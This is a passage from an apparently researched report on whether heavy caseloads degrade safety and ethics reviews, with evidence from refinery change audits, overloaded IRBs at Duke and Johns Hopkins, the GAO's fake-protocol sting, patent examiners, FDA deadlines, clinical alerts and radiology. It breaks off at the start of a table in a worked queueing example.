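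The percentage of late actions depends on the denominator. CCPS gives some versions of this metric that divide by all open actions and others that divide only by actions that have come due. BP's 32% figure uses all open actions. If BP had added 1,000 new actions with distant due dates, the figure would have fallen to about 22% without anyone completing an action.

A low number of overdue actions can also hide how old the open ones are. In December 2005 only three of Carson's roughly 200 open hazard-study actions were overdue, but some were more than eight years old. In May 2006 the Baker Panel's consultants found about half of the refinery's hazard-study actions from 2001 to 2004 still open.

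Some measures get closer to the quality of review. CCPS suggests grading each sampled form by the share of requirements it meets, so that a form meeting 20 of 25 scores 0.8, and giving more weight to the most important requirements. Without the weights, a form missing a training date scores the same as one missing the hazard review. Even a perfect score shows only that staff followed the procedure.

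CCPS also suggests counting how many start-ups after a change had no safety problems caused by that change. This measures results instead of paperwork, but CCPS acknowledges that some problems appear long after the plant restarts. The Williams valves, for example, would have passed this test for twelve years. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, recommends tracking safety metrics but cautions that even those meant to give early warning are "not predictive of the future".

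### Few audits report both volume and quality

*Management of change auditing system* (Garland, 2011) describes a company whose own plant staff audited whether people recognised changes and started the management of change process for them, and whether they then completed it correctly. The company tracked the results to find systemic problems. A plant that also recorded how many requests each reviewer handled could see whether the results got worse as reviewers' workloads grew.

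Regulators' audits seldom allow this comparison. Contra Costa County, California, inspects the refineries in its area. Contra Costa Health's *Final Findings from December 2023 Unannounced Inspection at PBF Martinez Refining Company* (2024) explains that the county inspected the refinery early because of incidents over the previous year and anonymous complaints. In what appears to be the same inspection, county staff read 14 completed MOCs, checked six in the field and made no recommendations.

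That is only partly reassuring. Even if 19% of the refinery's forms had been faulty, a random sample of 14 would have had about a one in twenty chance of including none of them. The sample also covered only completed MOCs, and the inspectors' summary doesn't include the number of overdue ones. In another audit, Contra Costa Health found that some MOC records lacked the required evidence of training, but its summary doesn't say how many.

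The sources that give a site's volume of changes don't count the faults. H2tools reports 100 changes a month but says only that "several" had late approvals. Tew and colleagues report 500 a quarter and describe the faults with words such as "often" and "many". Neither source includes a quieter site, or a quieter period at the same site, for comparison. All the faults could come from weak enforcement or poor training, which Tew and colleagues emphasise. If so, they would also appear at low volumes.

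If an electronic system recorded when each reviewer opened and signed a form, auditors could use it to compare reviews from busy and quiet months. They could take a random sample of changes from each, have someone who does not know the month review them again, and compare the faults the original reviewers missed. They would need to match the changes by difficulty, because busy months often include maintenance shutdowns, when crews find that new equipment does not fit and ask for alterations on the spot.

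## What happened to research review committees with more protocols than they could read?

An institutional review board (IRB) does much of its work in meetings, so an outsider can count the agenda items and time the discussion, whereas plant auditors can rarely see how long a reviewer spent on a form. Federal investigators observed IRB meetings this way at several American university hospitals in the late 1990s, when boards were receiving far more protocols (the written plans for studies) than before.

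A review board with more protocols than it can read can let them wait, and researchers soon notice the delay. It can also review each protocol less carefully, which may go unnoticed for years. Or it can concentrate on things an inspector will check, such as minutes and the wording of consent forms, and spend less effort judging whether the study is dangerous. A board can do all three at once, but evidence of one is not evidence of the others.

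### Ninety-one items in two and a half hours

The Office of Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the Department of Health and Human Services, gathered information from about 75 boards, visited six academic health centres and attended meetings for its report *Institutional Review Boards* (1998). At the sites it studied, the number of new studies needing review had risen by an average of 42% in five years, and some boards were handling more than 2,000 protocols. Many boards had the same staff and budget as before.

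The latest meetings at these sites typically lasted about two and a half hours. On average they covered 18 new studies, 9 expedited reviews, 43 amendments to approved studies and 21 reports of adverse events (harms or unexpected reactions among participants). That left about 1 minute 40 seconds for each of the 91 items.

No board would divide its time so evenly. The chair or an experienced member can do an expedited review outside the meeting, so it may need only a mention there. If the board spent one minute on each amendment and adverse-event report, it would have 86 minutes left for the new studies, a little under five minutes each. The inspectors also cited a 1996 finding by the General Accounting Office, Congress's investigative agency, that some boards may spend only one or two minutes on a study.

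These figures measure only discussion, and members may have read the protocols beforehand. Many boards assigned each protocol to a few reviewers, who summarised it for everyone else. Some boards said little or nothing about a study unless an assigned reviewer raised a concern. This can work if the assigned reviewers are careful and know the field, but the vote then overstates how many people checked the study. Two independent readers who each catch half of all serious faults would together catch three-quarters of them, and another sixteen members who vote without reading would not catch any more.

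The evidence of shallow review is strongest for studies already under way, which federal rules at the time required boards to review again at least once a year. At one meeting, the inspectors watched a board approve several annual reviews and amendments in the last 15 minutes. At another, which ran for almost six hours, members were visibly in a hurry to finish. One member said he looked through the annual summaries during the meeting to see whether a patient had died, and generally asked no questions if none had.

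The same boards were also slow. Academic health centres could rarely finish an initial review within a month, while independent boards, most of them businesses, often took little more than a week. A protocol could wait weeks for a place on the agenda and then get five minutes of discussion, so a long wait was not evidence of a thorough review.

The HHS Office of Inspector General did not audit individual boards or claim that participants were suffering widespread harm. Two associations, one for research ethics professionals and one for medical colleges, objected that some of the wording in its report was alarmist and went further than its methods justified. They had a point about the main finding, that the boards' effectiveness was "in jeopardy", because nobody had measured effectiveness. Most board officials thought their boards were doing well, but the reason they gave inspectors was nearly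 always the lack of serious problems or complaints.

### Duke: one board for 2,000 studies

In December 1998, staff from the Office for Protection from Research Risks, which then oversaw research funded by the US Department of Health and Human Services, made a routine visit to Duke University Medical Center. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Government halts Duke's human research* (1999), they found meetings without a quorum, inconsistent records and a failure to carry out "substantive and meaningful continuing review". One official wrote that Duke did so much research that it needed more than one fully functional review board.

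Duke submitted two plans to fix the problems, and the office rejected both. On 10 May 1999 it barred the medical center from enrolling participants, which halted about 2,000 experiments for four days. One cardiologist had to send home a patient with chest pains on the first day of an experimental therapy.

Under the annual review rule, Duke's board had to re-review each of its 2,000 active studies every year, or about 38 a week. At ten minutes each, that would take more than six hours a week, on top of new studies, amendments and adverse events. Some of the studies may have qualified for expedited review, but someone still had to read them.

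Duke's board examined 400 protocols in 1974, and by early 2000 the university was reviewing about 2,200 a year, according to Duke Health's *Federal Oversight of Clinical Trials Needs to be Simplified to Increase Effectiveness*. The two Duke leaders quoted there argued that some of the work was pointless. Boards usually had to review every grant application, including its budget, before it went to the government, although less than a third would receive funding. The two leaders proposed a quick initial screen, with full review only for projects likely to get money.

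Duke agreed to review 274 protocols again and to set up a second board by 1 June, three weeks after the suspension began, according to Duke Chronicle's *Duke research ban echoes around U.S* (1999). A second board halves the load on the first, but its members need training to know what to look for. In a 1995 survey of 172 university boards, cited by the HHS Office of Inspector General, a quarter gave their members no training, and most of the rest gave less than four hours.

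According to Duke Health's *Duke Medical Center Acts to Strengthen Procedures for Human Subject Studies*, the suspension concerned administrative procedures and was not due to improper care. The regulators' published complaints do not identify any dangerous study that the board approved. The case is good evidence that the board was overloaded, kept poor records and did weak annual reviews, but it provides little evidence of how many hazards the board missed. The 274 repeat reviews could have helped to answer that if someone had counted how many studies needed changes that reviewers should have required the first time.

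### Johns Hopkins: approval without discussion

The review board at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore approved a study that killed Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old. She was the third volunteer to inhale a chemical called hexamethonium in an experiment on how airways relax. The investigators had bought a batch labelled for laboratory use only. The first volunteer had a cough and shortness of breath for eight days, with reduced lung function. The investigators did not promptly report this, and they gave the chemical to more people before the symptoms had cleared.

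The Office for Human Research Protections (2001), the successor to the office that suspended Duke, sent Hopkins its findings in a letter on 19 July. It found that the board at the university's Bayview Medical Center had approved the study without obtaining published literature linking hexamethonium to lung damage, which the board could have found through routine database searches and recent textbooks. The board had also not asked for data on how inhaling the chemical affects animals. The study was not eligible for expedited review, so the board should have considered it at a full meeting, but it never did.

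This was normal at Hopkins. The office listened to recordings of two meetings, read the available minutes and talked to board members, and concluded that most protocols were "neither individually presented nor discussed" at any meeting. Nearly all annual reviews were handled the same way. The FDA, the federal drug regulator, found that a subcommittee looked at studies first and the full board then approved many of them together. On 12 December 2000, the School of Medicine's board approved 26 protocols in one vote after discussing three of them.

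A subcommittee can read carefully, and at Hopkins its members did raise problems. In one study, a member asked for simpler wording about the risks, and the day before the December meeting another noted that the revised consent form was still too technical. The FDA cited this as an example of concerns that the minutes did not always show the full board had resolved. Similarly, final approvers at Irving Oil's refinery signed changes whose risks reviewers had already marked as intolerable.

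The office suspended nearly all of Hopkins's federally funded research on people, including 2,400 experiments with 15,000 patients and volunteers, according to PBS's *Research Halt*. Hopkins had three review boards at the time, two of them at the School of Medicine. For comparison, Emory University had four committees of 18 to 20 people for 2,058 active protocols in 2001.

| Institution | Boards | Studies | Studies per board | Annual reviews per board each week |
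|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke, 1999 | 1 | about 2,000 | about 2,000 | 38 |
| Johns Hopkins, 2001 | 3 | 2,400 | 800 | 15 |
| Emory, 2001 | 4 | 2,058 | about 515 | 10 |

The Hopkins figures are averages and leave out research without federal money, so the School of Medicine's boards probably had more to do than the table shows. Even 15 annual reviews, at ten minutes each, would fill a weekly meeting of two and a half hours. Emory's committees had a lighter load and more time, but there is no comparable measure of how well they used it.

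Overload plausibly explains what happened at the School of Medicine. The office wrote that its findings there might be signs of boards "overburdened by the large volume of research", and that so much research needed more than two working boards and more staff. It had no count of hours, so it based this on its experience with other institutions. But the Bayview board approved the fatal study, and the office expressed no such concern about that board. The Bayview board may have been busy too, or it may have copied the habits of the School of Medicine's boards. A literature search would probably have taken about an hour, and the investigators, who had only their own study to prepare, had not found the warnings either.

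California Healthline's *Johns Hopkins University Ordered to Halt Human Research* reports that the university's dean called many of the complaints "bureaucratic", citing criticism of how long the boards took to type their minutes. The School of Medicine had no minutes yet for 18 of its last 21 meetings. The missing minutes covered more than nine months and would have shown how few studies the boards were discussing, though the late typing itself didn't hurt anyone.

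Under terms that the Office for Human Research Protections set on 22 July, most of the suspended studies could restart only after a board had reviewed and approved each one at a meeting. Spending ten minutes on each of the 2,400 studies would take 400 hours, or 160 meetings of two and a half hours. Some studies qualified for expedited review, so the actual total was lower, but the workload may explain why the boards had been voting on studies in blocks.

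Hopkins created another board to share the work. By October, the Office for Human Research Protections was praising the Bayview board's reviews. At the School of Medicine, each study was on the agenda, but the office noted that the chair dominated the discussion of many protocols, which appeared to discourage others from contributing. After a visit in June 2002, the office described a "markedly enhanced system" and judged that the university had completed the required actions.

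### A fake device and three commercial boards

In 2008 and 2009, investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO, formerly the General Accounting Office) sent a deliberately flawed protocol to three independent review boards. In *Human Subjects Research*, Kutz (2009) told Congress that his team had invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a gel to help women heal after surgery. Surgeons would pour a litre of the gel into the patient's abdomen. The protocol was vague, and the gel matched several of the FDA's examples of devices that pose a significant risk.

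Two of the boards asked questions that the investigators lacked the expertise to answer. One noticed a reference to animal tests and requested the results, and a member of the other called the protocol the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third, Coast IRB, approved the protocol by seven votes to none. The investigators had falsely claimed that the FDA had already cleared the device. Coast accepted this without checking the FDA's public database and concluded that no risk assessment was needed. It mainly asked the company to rewrite the consent form at a fifth-grade reading level.

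That request is a small example of attention going to paperwork. Simpler wording helps participants only if someone has checked that the risks it describes are real. Kutz also recalled that in 1996 GAO had found boards spending one or two minutes per review, and that these boards often concentrated on the consent form. Reviewers can read a form quickly and see its faults on the page, but to notice a missing animal study they have to think about what should be there.

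The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012) records a hearing at which Congress questioned Coast's chief executive. Coast's board usually voted within 48 hours of receiving a protocol. The doctor mainly responsible for the gel protocol had told colleagues that it looked fine. Another doctor asked whether the FDA had really cleared the gel but said the answer would not change his recommendation, and nobody followed up. The chair voted to approve without reading the whole protocol. Five months later, after the House committee asked for documents, Coast's staff took four or five hours to work out that the study was a sham.

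A congressman said Coast's own records showed that its board had approved all 356 protocols it reviewed over five years, with one dissent in 2,492 votes. The chief executive disputed the count. He said that Coast had approved more protocols than that, that the 356 might be the ones it had audited, and that audits had overturned some approvals. Even if the figure is right, a perfect approval rate is weaker evidence of rubber-stamping than it seems, because boards often ask for changes before the final vote, and those changes may make a bad study acceptable. The fake study is better evidence because it went through the same process without its main danger being addressed.

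By the congressman's numbers, Coast approved 356 protocols in five years, fewer than two a week, which does not look like an overload. The load was heavier if the chief executive was right, but nobody at the hearing suggested that protocols were piling up. Coast marketed itself on speed, advertising next-day documents, and offered a coupon for a free review. A company that promises fast answers can end up with the same shallow review as a university board with too many protocols, and adding members would not help much if the promise stays the same.

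The test doesn't measure how common such approvals are. The investigators chose boards whose initial paperwork looked light, and even if they had picked the boards at random, one approval in three would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. None of the three boards, including the careful ones, questioned the forged licence. Coast closed soon afterwards, leaving about 300 active trials to transfer to other boards, according to CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation*.

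### Inspectors who checked the records

Federal oversight gave boards good reasons to care about paperwork. In 1997 the FDA made just under 200 inspection visits, when the country had an estimated 3,000 to 5,000 boards. If the visits were spread evenly, a board would see an inspector about once every 15 to 25 years. Inspectors looked almost entirely at procedure, such as attendance, complete minutes and whether the consent form had the required parts. They did not examine how a board judged whether participants understood the form. The HHS Office of Inspector General recommended fewer procedural requirements and regular evaluations of how well boards performed, but the FDA had reservations because it saw great value in its existing inspections.

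It is harder to show that overloaded boards responded by neglecting risk while perfecting their files. Duke's records were inconsistent, and most of the minutes at Hopkins did not exist. Between October 1998 and June 2002, the federal office issued 1,120 citations to 155 institutions, 1,014 of them for failings by boards, according to *Common compliance problems* (2004). Boards under pressure seem to have let both paperwork and reviews slip. Inspectors concentrated on paperwork, but the limited evidence that boards did the same comes mainly from the boards' interest in consent forms.

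The government also granted some approvals without examining the applications. Kutz's team registered a fictitious review board with HHS, and the department accepted it as the reviewer for the fictitious device company. A congressman revealed that the board's president was a three-legged dog named Trooper. Three employees handled about 300 board registrations and 300 company applications a month, or 200 each. If they did nothing else, they had 48 minutes for each one, which would have been enough time to discover that the company's address was only a mailbox.

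The law required HHS to consider whether a company's chosen board was adequate, and the director of the responsible office told Kutz that he would need more staff to do so. But officials also said further checks would not be worthwhile even with more resources, because they expected the later funding process to expose false applicants.

Reform was slow. Nearly two years after its first report, the inspector general found that few of its recommendations had taken effect, according to CancerNetwork's *Inspector General Office Report Finds Little Progress*. In its January 2023 report, *Institutional Review Boards*, GAO was still calling for action to improve federal oversight and examine the boards' effectiveness.

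### Animal and biosafety committees

Committees that approve research on animals face a similar flow of protocols. The best-known study of them, *Reliability of Protocol Reviews for Animal Research* (Plous and Herzog, 2001), tested whether two committees would agree on the same protocol, not how workload affects review. Fifty US university and college committees each supplied three protocols they had already reviewed, and a second committee reviewed each one. The two committees agreed no more often than chance would predict.

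Two committees can agree fairly often by chance. If each approves 60% of protocols and their decisions are unrelated, they will both approve 36% and both turn down 16%, so they will agree on 52%. At that level of agreement, knowing the first committee's decision doesn't help predict the second's. At least one of them must be making mistakes, or they must be applying different standards.

Disagreement between committees is a different fault from overload. Two committees with a whole day for each protocol could still disagree about how much pain an experiment justifies. Overload can even raise agreement, because two boards that approve everything unread will always agree. By the congressman's count, two boards like Coast's would have agreed 356 times out of 356. The animal study did not compare busy and quiet periods, so it is not evidence of long delays, shallow review or excessive paperwork.

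Institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) also review protocols at meetings, and their members usually have other jobs, so the pressures at Duke and Hopkins could arise there too. But the evidence from human-subjects boards doesn't show whether they do. A biosafety committee at a small college may see only a handful of projects a year and may instead struggle to find anyone who knows the organism. In 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which sets the guidelines these committees apply, began an initiative to modernise biosafety oversight. To learn whether committees are overloaded, the NIH would need to know how many projects each one receives, how long projects wait for review and how much time members spend on them.

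Since June 2025 the NIH has required institutions to publicly post the minutes of their biosafety committee meetings, so outsiders can compare the number of projects approved with the discussion recorded for each. Minutes that list a dozen approvals and no questions would deserve a closer look, though a committee that settles its questions by email beforehand could produce the same minutes.

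## Does the quality of review fall when reviewers have less time for each case?

Agendas and minutes can show that a committee had two minutes for a study, but not how the shortage of time affected the review. Measuring that effect requires comparing similar cases that reviewers handled with more time and with less, and allowing for the possibility that people who work fast are less careful to begin with. The best evidence comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, which cuts its reviewers' time on a fixed schedule.

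### Patent examiners who lose time at each promotion

A patent examiner decides whether an invention is new enough to patent by searching for earlier patents and publications that describe something similar and comparing them with the inventor's claims. She spends an average of nineteen hours on each application, including her exchanges with the applicant. The law presumes that applications are valid, so she has to grant the patent if she runs out of time before she can set out a reason to reject the application. Reviewers of plant changes face a milder version of this pressure, because they have to explain a refusal but can approve a change without comment.

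The patent office sets the expected hours for each application according to the technical field and the examiner's pay grade, and each promotion cuts them by 10 to 15%. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, followed about 9,000 examiners through their promotions, using nearly 1.2 million applications that the office had finished with by July 2012. They compared each examiner with herself at lower grades, so differences in strictness between examiners cannot explain the results. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so senior examiners should not receive better ones.

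The table gives the hours for compound tools, one of the simplest fields. Reviewers in complex fields get more than twice as long, but their time shrinks in the same proportions.

| Pay grade | Hours per application | Share of GS-7 time | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 (points) | Same, allowing for years of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 100% | – | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 88% | 3.8 | 2.6 |
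| GS-11 | 15.3 | 78% | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 70% | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 61% | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, can sign some decisions alone | 11.0 | 56% | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 52% | 18.6 | 10.3 |

Examiners granted 68% of the applications in the data, so a rise of 10 to 19 points is large. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had as much time per application as a GS-7 examiner, the office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year.

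Examiners also appear to have searched less. A patent lists relevant earlier documents, of which examiners found about 55% and applicants supplied the rest. The examiners' share fell by 5 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14, or by 2 points after allowing for years of service. Examiners also relied less on the most laborious kind of rejection, which combines several earlier documents to show that the invention was obvious.

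A higher grant rate among senior examiners could mean that junior examiners reject too many applications. To check, Frakes and Wasserman looked at about 172,000 US patents whose inventors had also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices apply similar standards and spend more on each application. Patents that examiners granted at GS-14 were 7 percentage points less likely to be granted in both places than patents granted at GS-7.

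As a rough calculation, suppose an examiner with plenty of time grants 60 of 100 applications, and 48% of those patents, or about 29, also succeed abroad. With half the time, she grants 70, and the foreign success rate drops by 7 points to 41%, which is again about 29. None of the ten extra patents would then have satisfied the foreign offices. The real figure is uncertain because both estimates have margins of error and inventors who apply in three places are not typical. But the calculation suggests that the examiner caught fewer bad applications, rather than just becoming less fussy about good ones.

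The main threat to this conclusion is that promotion changes more than the time an examiner has. She gains authority to sign some decisions alone while at GS-13 and all of them at GS-14, so she might grant more because nobody is checking. Frakes and Wasserman point out that grant rates also rose at the earlier promotions, which brought no such authority, though they acknowledge that supervisors may informally check less at those grades too. However, obviousness rejections fell more than other kinds, as one would expect if examiners were short of time. Examiners who were merely slacking would have had less reason to cut back on one kind more than the others.

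### Does practice make up for lost time?

However, examiners in the patent data eventually became stricter within a single grade, where the hours per case stay the same. An examiner's grant rate jumped when she reached GS-14, but by her ninth year there it had dropped by more than 5 points. Her obviousness rejections recovered over the same period. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners learn to build rejections more efficiently, until the next promotion sets them back.

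Not every kind of experience helped. Across all grades, examiners' estimated grant rate was about 7 percentage points higher in their third and fourth years than in their first two. The rate then declined, and returned to its starting level after fourteen years. Long practice appears to offset some of the loss of time, but it took many years, and the examiners had a steady time allowance while they were learning. A reviewer whose caseload doubles in six months has neither the years to learn nor a steady allowance.

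### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees in return for a promise of prompt decisions. The agency commits to deciding nine out of ten applications by a deadline, which is six months for drugs that offer a significant advance and ten months for the rest (twelve before 1997). If the agency misses these targets, it could lose some of the fee income.

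The deadlines changed the timing of the agency's drug approvals. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, calculated the monthly chance of approval for drugs still under review. For priority drugs, the chance in month six was eight times as high as in month four. By month eight, after the deadline, it had fallen nearly twelvefold. There was no such peak before 1992. For ordinary drugs, the peak came in month twelve under the original deadline and month ten under the new one, a shift that is hard to explain except by the deadline.

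It is disputed whether the late rush let through dangerous drugs. In *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared drugs the agency approved shortly before a deadline with all others. They counted a safety problem when a drug later left the market for safety reasons or received a black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. They reported problems in 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline and 3% of the rest.

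The FDA said that it could not reproduce these numbers. One of its officials, Douglas Throckmorton, told an industry conference that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. In July 2008 Carpenter published corrected figures of 15% for the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% for the 226 others. He admitted that his team had "omitted four or five of the black box warnings" but said that the agency's records had missed many too, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Only 28% of his drugs were approved near a deadline, so he and Throckmorton must have been counting differently.

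These percentages correspond to about 13 drugs with problems near a deadline and about 11 among the rest. With so few cases, the data errors matter a great deal. If four of the 13 were mistakes, the comparison would be 10% against 5%, and chance could plausibly produce a gap that size.

The 2012 study of 337 drugs adjusted for each drug's novelty, the disease it treated and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. If 5% of other drugs later needed a warning, about 15% of those approved near the deadline would. Withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal figure probably depends on a small number of drugs.

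Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed the 2012 study as well, writing in *Time Enough for Safety* that it had clear errors in its data and left out obvious alternative explanations. After they corrected the data and added variables, the link between deadlines and safety problems was no longer robust or statistically significant. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also written to the journal in reply to the 2008 paper.

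Difficult drugs complicate the comparison too. A review may have lasted until the deadline because the evidence was troubling, and such a drug might have caused more harm however carefully the agency examined it. These drugs had also spent longer under review than drugs approved in month four, so the deadline would have rushed only the last stage, when the agency settles the wording of the label and the plans for managing risks. Carpenter and colleagues found some support for this in records of the FDA's advisory committees. A black-box warning added later may therefore mean that the agency was right to approve the drug but wrote an inadequate label.

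Comparing approvals by calendar date is cleaner, since the date a review ends does not change how dangerous the drug is. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that approvals surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, although regulators have no formal quota to meet at those times. In their data from the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64% of approvals came in December, more than twice the share it would have if approvals were spread evenly across the year. Drugs approved in these surges later had more reported hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, especially those that regulators had rushed most.

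This study strengthens the evidence that hurried approval does harm, because it doesn't depend on the disputed classification of drugs near the FDA's deadlines. It is still observational, and companies with weak applications might press harder for a decision before the end of the year. None of the drug studies measures how often regulators approve drugs under pressure, because they include only approved drugs. An agency can also meet a deadline by rejecting an application and sending it back to the company.

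### Clinicians who get more alerts

Doctors make much smaller decisions in far greater numbers when they respond to software alerts. The software may remind a doctor that a vaccine or test is due when she opens a patient's electronic record, or warn her when she prescribes a drug that it interacts with another or that the patient is allergic to it. She can accept or override the alert. Overriding a drug alert lets the prescription stand, so a high override rate corresponds to a high approval rate.

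*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) covers 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community health centres in and around New York City from 2010 to mid-2013. They received about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts, and accepted about a fifth of the reminders and less than 1% of the drug alerts.

Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower likelihood of accepting a given reminder. Clinicians who received more than the median of 3.2 reminders per visit accepted 15.8% of them, compared with 26.7% for the others. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that a clinician had already seen for the same patient that year was associated with a further 10% drop in that likelihood.

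A 30% drop in acceptance with each added reminder means that extra reminders may achieve almost nothing. Suppose a clinician who sees two reminders a visit accepts 25% of them, or one every two visits. At three reminders the rate falls to 17.5%, and at four to about 12%. She still accepts roughly one every two visits, but she dismisses more. If the important reminders are no more noticeable than the others, she misses more of them as the total grows.

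Clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits in a year were no less likely to accept alerts. But annual totals are a crude measure of pressure, since a part-time doctor with packed days could have the same total as a full-time colleague with long appointments. Ancker and colleagues had no data on time pressure or interruptions. Their result is good evidence that a large annual caseload does not by itself make clinicians dismiss alerts, but weak evidence about how they respond to alerts when rushed.

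They also tracked six newly introduced reminders to look for a decline over time. Only one, for flu vaccination, peaked early and then fell, and later in the season more patients had presumably had the vaccine elsewhere.

Ancker and colleagues did not check whether the overrides were mistakes, so their study measures something close to an approval rate. Doctors often override an alert for good reason, because they have information that the software lacks. Clinicians with more reminders per visit may also have had patients for whom the reminders were less suitable, though the analysis adjusted for how many illnesses their patients had. A chart review by Miller, Boro and colleagues (2011) came closer to measuring a catch rate. Experts judged which overrides of warnings about the blood thinner warfarin were inappropriate, and the only factor linked to inappropriate overrides was the number of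 less important alerts that had appeared at the same time.

Other researchers have found no link between the number of alerts and the share overridden. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) saw none across earlier studies, in which clinicians overrode 49 to 96% of alerts, and Bryant, Fletcher and Payne (2014) found no correlation either. Comparing hospitals may hide an effect, since a hospital with few alerts may have badly chosen ones. In one children's hospital, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts, but the remaining alerts were both fewer and more relevant, so the effect of volume alone is unclear.

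### Radiologists who read faster

A radiologist's mistakes are easier to count because a colleague can read the same scan again, but the evidence on speed is rougher than the patent data. A 2024 review, *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging*, cites an estimate that reading twice as fast raises the risk of overlooking something by 25%. At that rate, a radiologist who misses 4 of every 100 abnormalities at normal speed would miss 5 at double speed. She would also see twice as many patients, so she would miss two and a half times as many abnormalities per hour.

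A hospital with a long queue might reasonably accept that trade-off, since missing five findings could do less harm than leaving half the scans unread for another week. The same reasoning would not justify a hurried safety review, because delaying a scan can leave a disease untreated, while delaying an experiment usually harms nobody.

The review also cites research in which errors rose significantly when radiologists read more than 20 CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis in a day. Its own survey of 35 radiologists in southern France found that 80% read more than 20 CT scans in a four-hour shift, which leaves less than twelve minutes for each. The survey covered CT scans in general, some of which are quicker to read, so it doesn't show that 80% of these radiologists exceeded the workload at which errors rose in the cited research.

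Error counts are weak evidence about fatigue unless they are sorted by workload. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* describes 993 emergency scans that trainees had reported overnight. Consultants reread them and found 144 discrepancies, 56 serious enough to alter the patient's treatment. The trainees averaged 47 scans and about seven discrepancies a shift, but that average would be the same whether the discrepancies were spread evenly over the 21 shifts or came mostly from the busiest ones.

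High volume may help in some kinds of reading. *Radiologist burnout*, a 2026 article, argues that reading large batches of screening images without interruption lets radiologists recalibrate, because the many normal images remind them what healthy tissue looks like. The article does not measure this effect. If it is right, the benefit would depend on the cases being similar and on the radiologist reading them without interruption. Unrelated change requests would not offer the same repetition or allow quick comparison.

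### Steady decline or threshold?

Most of these studies cannot show whether quality declines gradually or holds up until some point and then collapses, which an organisation would want to know before limiting a reviewer's workload. The radiology research compared days above 20 scans with days below, and a steady decline would also produce more errors on the busier days. A 2026 review of hospital alerts, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, cites a similar comparison by Slight and colleagues, in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts in a shift overrode more of them and reported being less vigilant than nurses who received fewer than 10. Ancker and colleagues fitted a model that assumes the same proportional drop for every extra reminder, so it could not have revealed a threshold.

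The patent data allow a test because examiners lose time in six steps as they move up in grade. Compared with GS-7, the grant rate at every later grade was 0.31 to 0.39 percentage points higher for each 1% cut in hours, or 0.15 to 0.21 points after allowing for years of service. The grant rate rose roughly in proportion to the cut in hours, with no sudden jump at any grade.

The data show this steady decline only over a limited range. No examiner lost more than about half of her time, and even the shortest allowance was ten hours. The results don't show what happens when a reviewer's time per case falls from forty minutes to fifteen seconds, and a threshold could easily lie in between.

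None of these reviewers was judging the safety of a laboratory experiment. A patent examiner works alone under a legal presumption in favour of granting, a doctor overriding an alert knows the patient, and a drug reviewer has months and a large team. A biosafety committee has several members and no duty to approve, which might protect it, but its members may rarely learn what they missed. The effect probably runs in the same direction for biosafety committees, but its size may differ from those in the table below.

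| Setting | What rose | What happened to approvals | What happened to errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent applications (Frakes and Wasserman) | Time pressure, as hours per application fell by about half | Grant rate rose by 10 to 19 points | Patents were 7 points less likely to succeed in both Europe and Japan |
| The same examiners within one grade | Years of practice at the same hours | Grant rate eventually fell | Not measured separately |
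| US drug reviews near formal deadlines (Carpenter and colleagues) | Pressure to decide in time | Approvals bunched before the deadline; approval rate unknown | Safety problems in 15% of drugs against 5%; Schick and colleagues found no reliable link in later data |
| Drug reviews in five jurisdictions (Cohen and colleagues) | Pressure to finish before holidays and year-end | 18.64% came in December | More reported hospitalisations and deaths |
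| Clinic reminders (Ancker and colleagues) | Reminders per visit | Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each extra one | Not measured |
| The same clinics | Visits per year | No change | Not measured |
| Radiology (*The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging*) | Reading speed, doubled | Not applicable | 25% higher risk of overlooking something, an estimate cited from earlier work |

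## Why do careful reviewers start to miss things?

Even a reviewer who never gets tired or careless will miss more when he has less time for each request. Suppose a safety reviewer has 360 minutes a day for approvals and needs 30 minutes to examine a request properly, so he can handle 12 a day. If 60 arrive each day and he keeps to 30 minutes, the queue grows by 48 a day. After ten working days, 480 requests are waiting, and a new one has to wait 40 working days. He could instead keep up by spending six minutes on each request.

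The queue does no harm to safety as long as the work really does wait, but everyone with a request in it has a reason to press him to go faster. To see what going faster costs, suppose that 5% of requests are harmful and that his chance of catching a harmful one in t minutes is

1 − exp(−t/15).

This curve is an assumption for illustration, not based on measurements of real reviewers. It gives him about a 6% chance each minute of spotting a fault he has not yet spotted.

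| Requests a day | Minutes each | Catch rate | Harmful requests a day | Caught | Missed |
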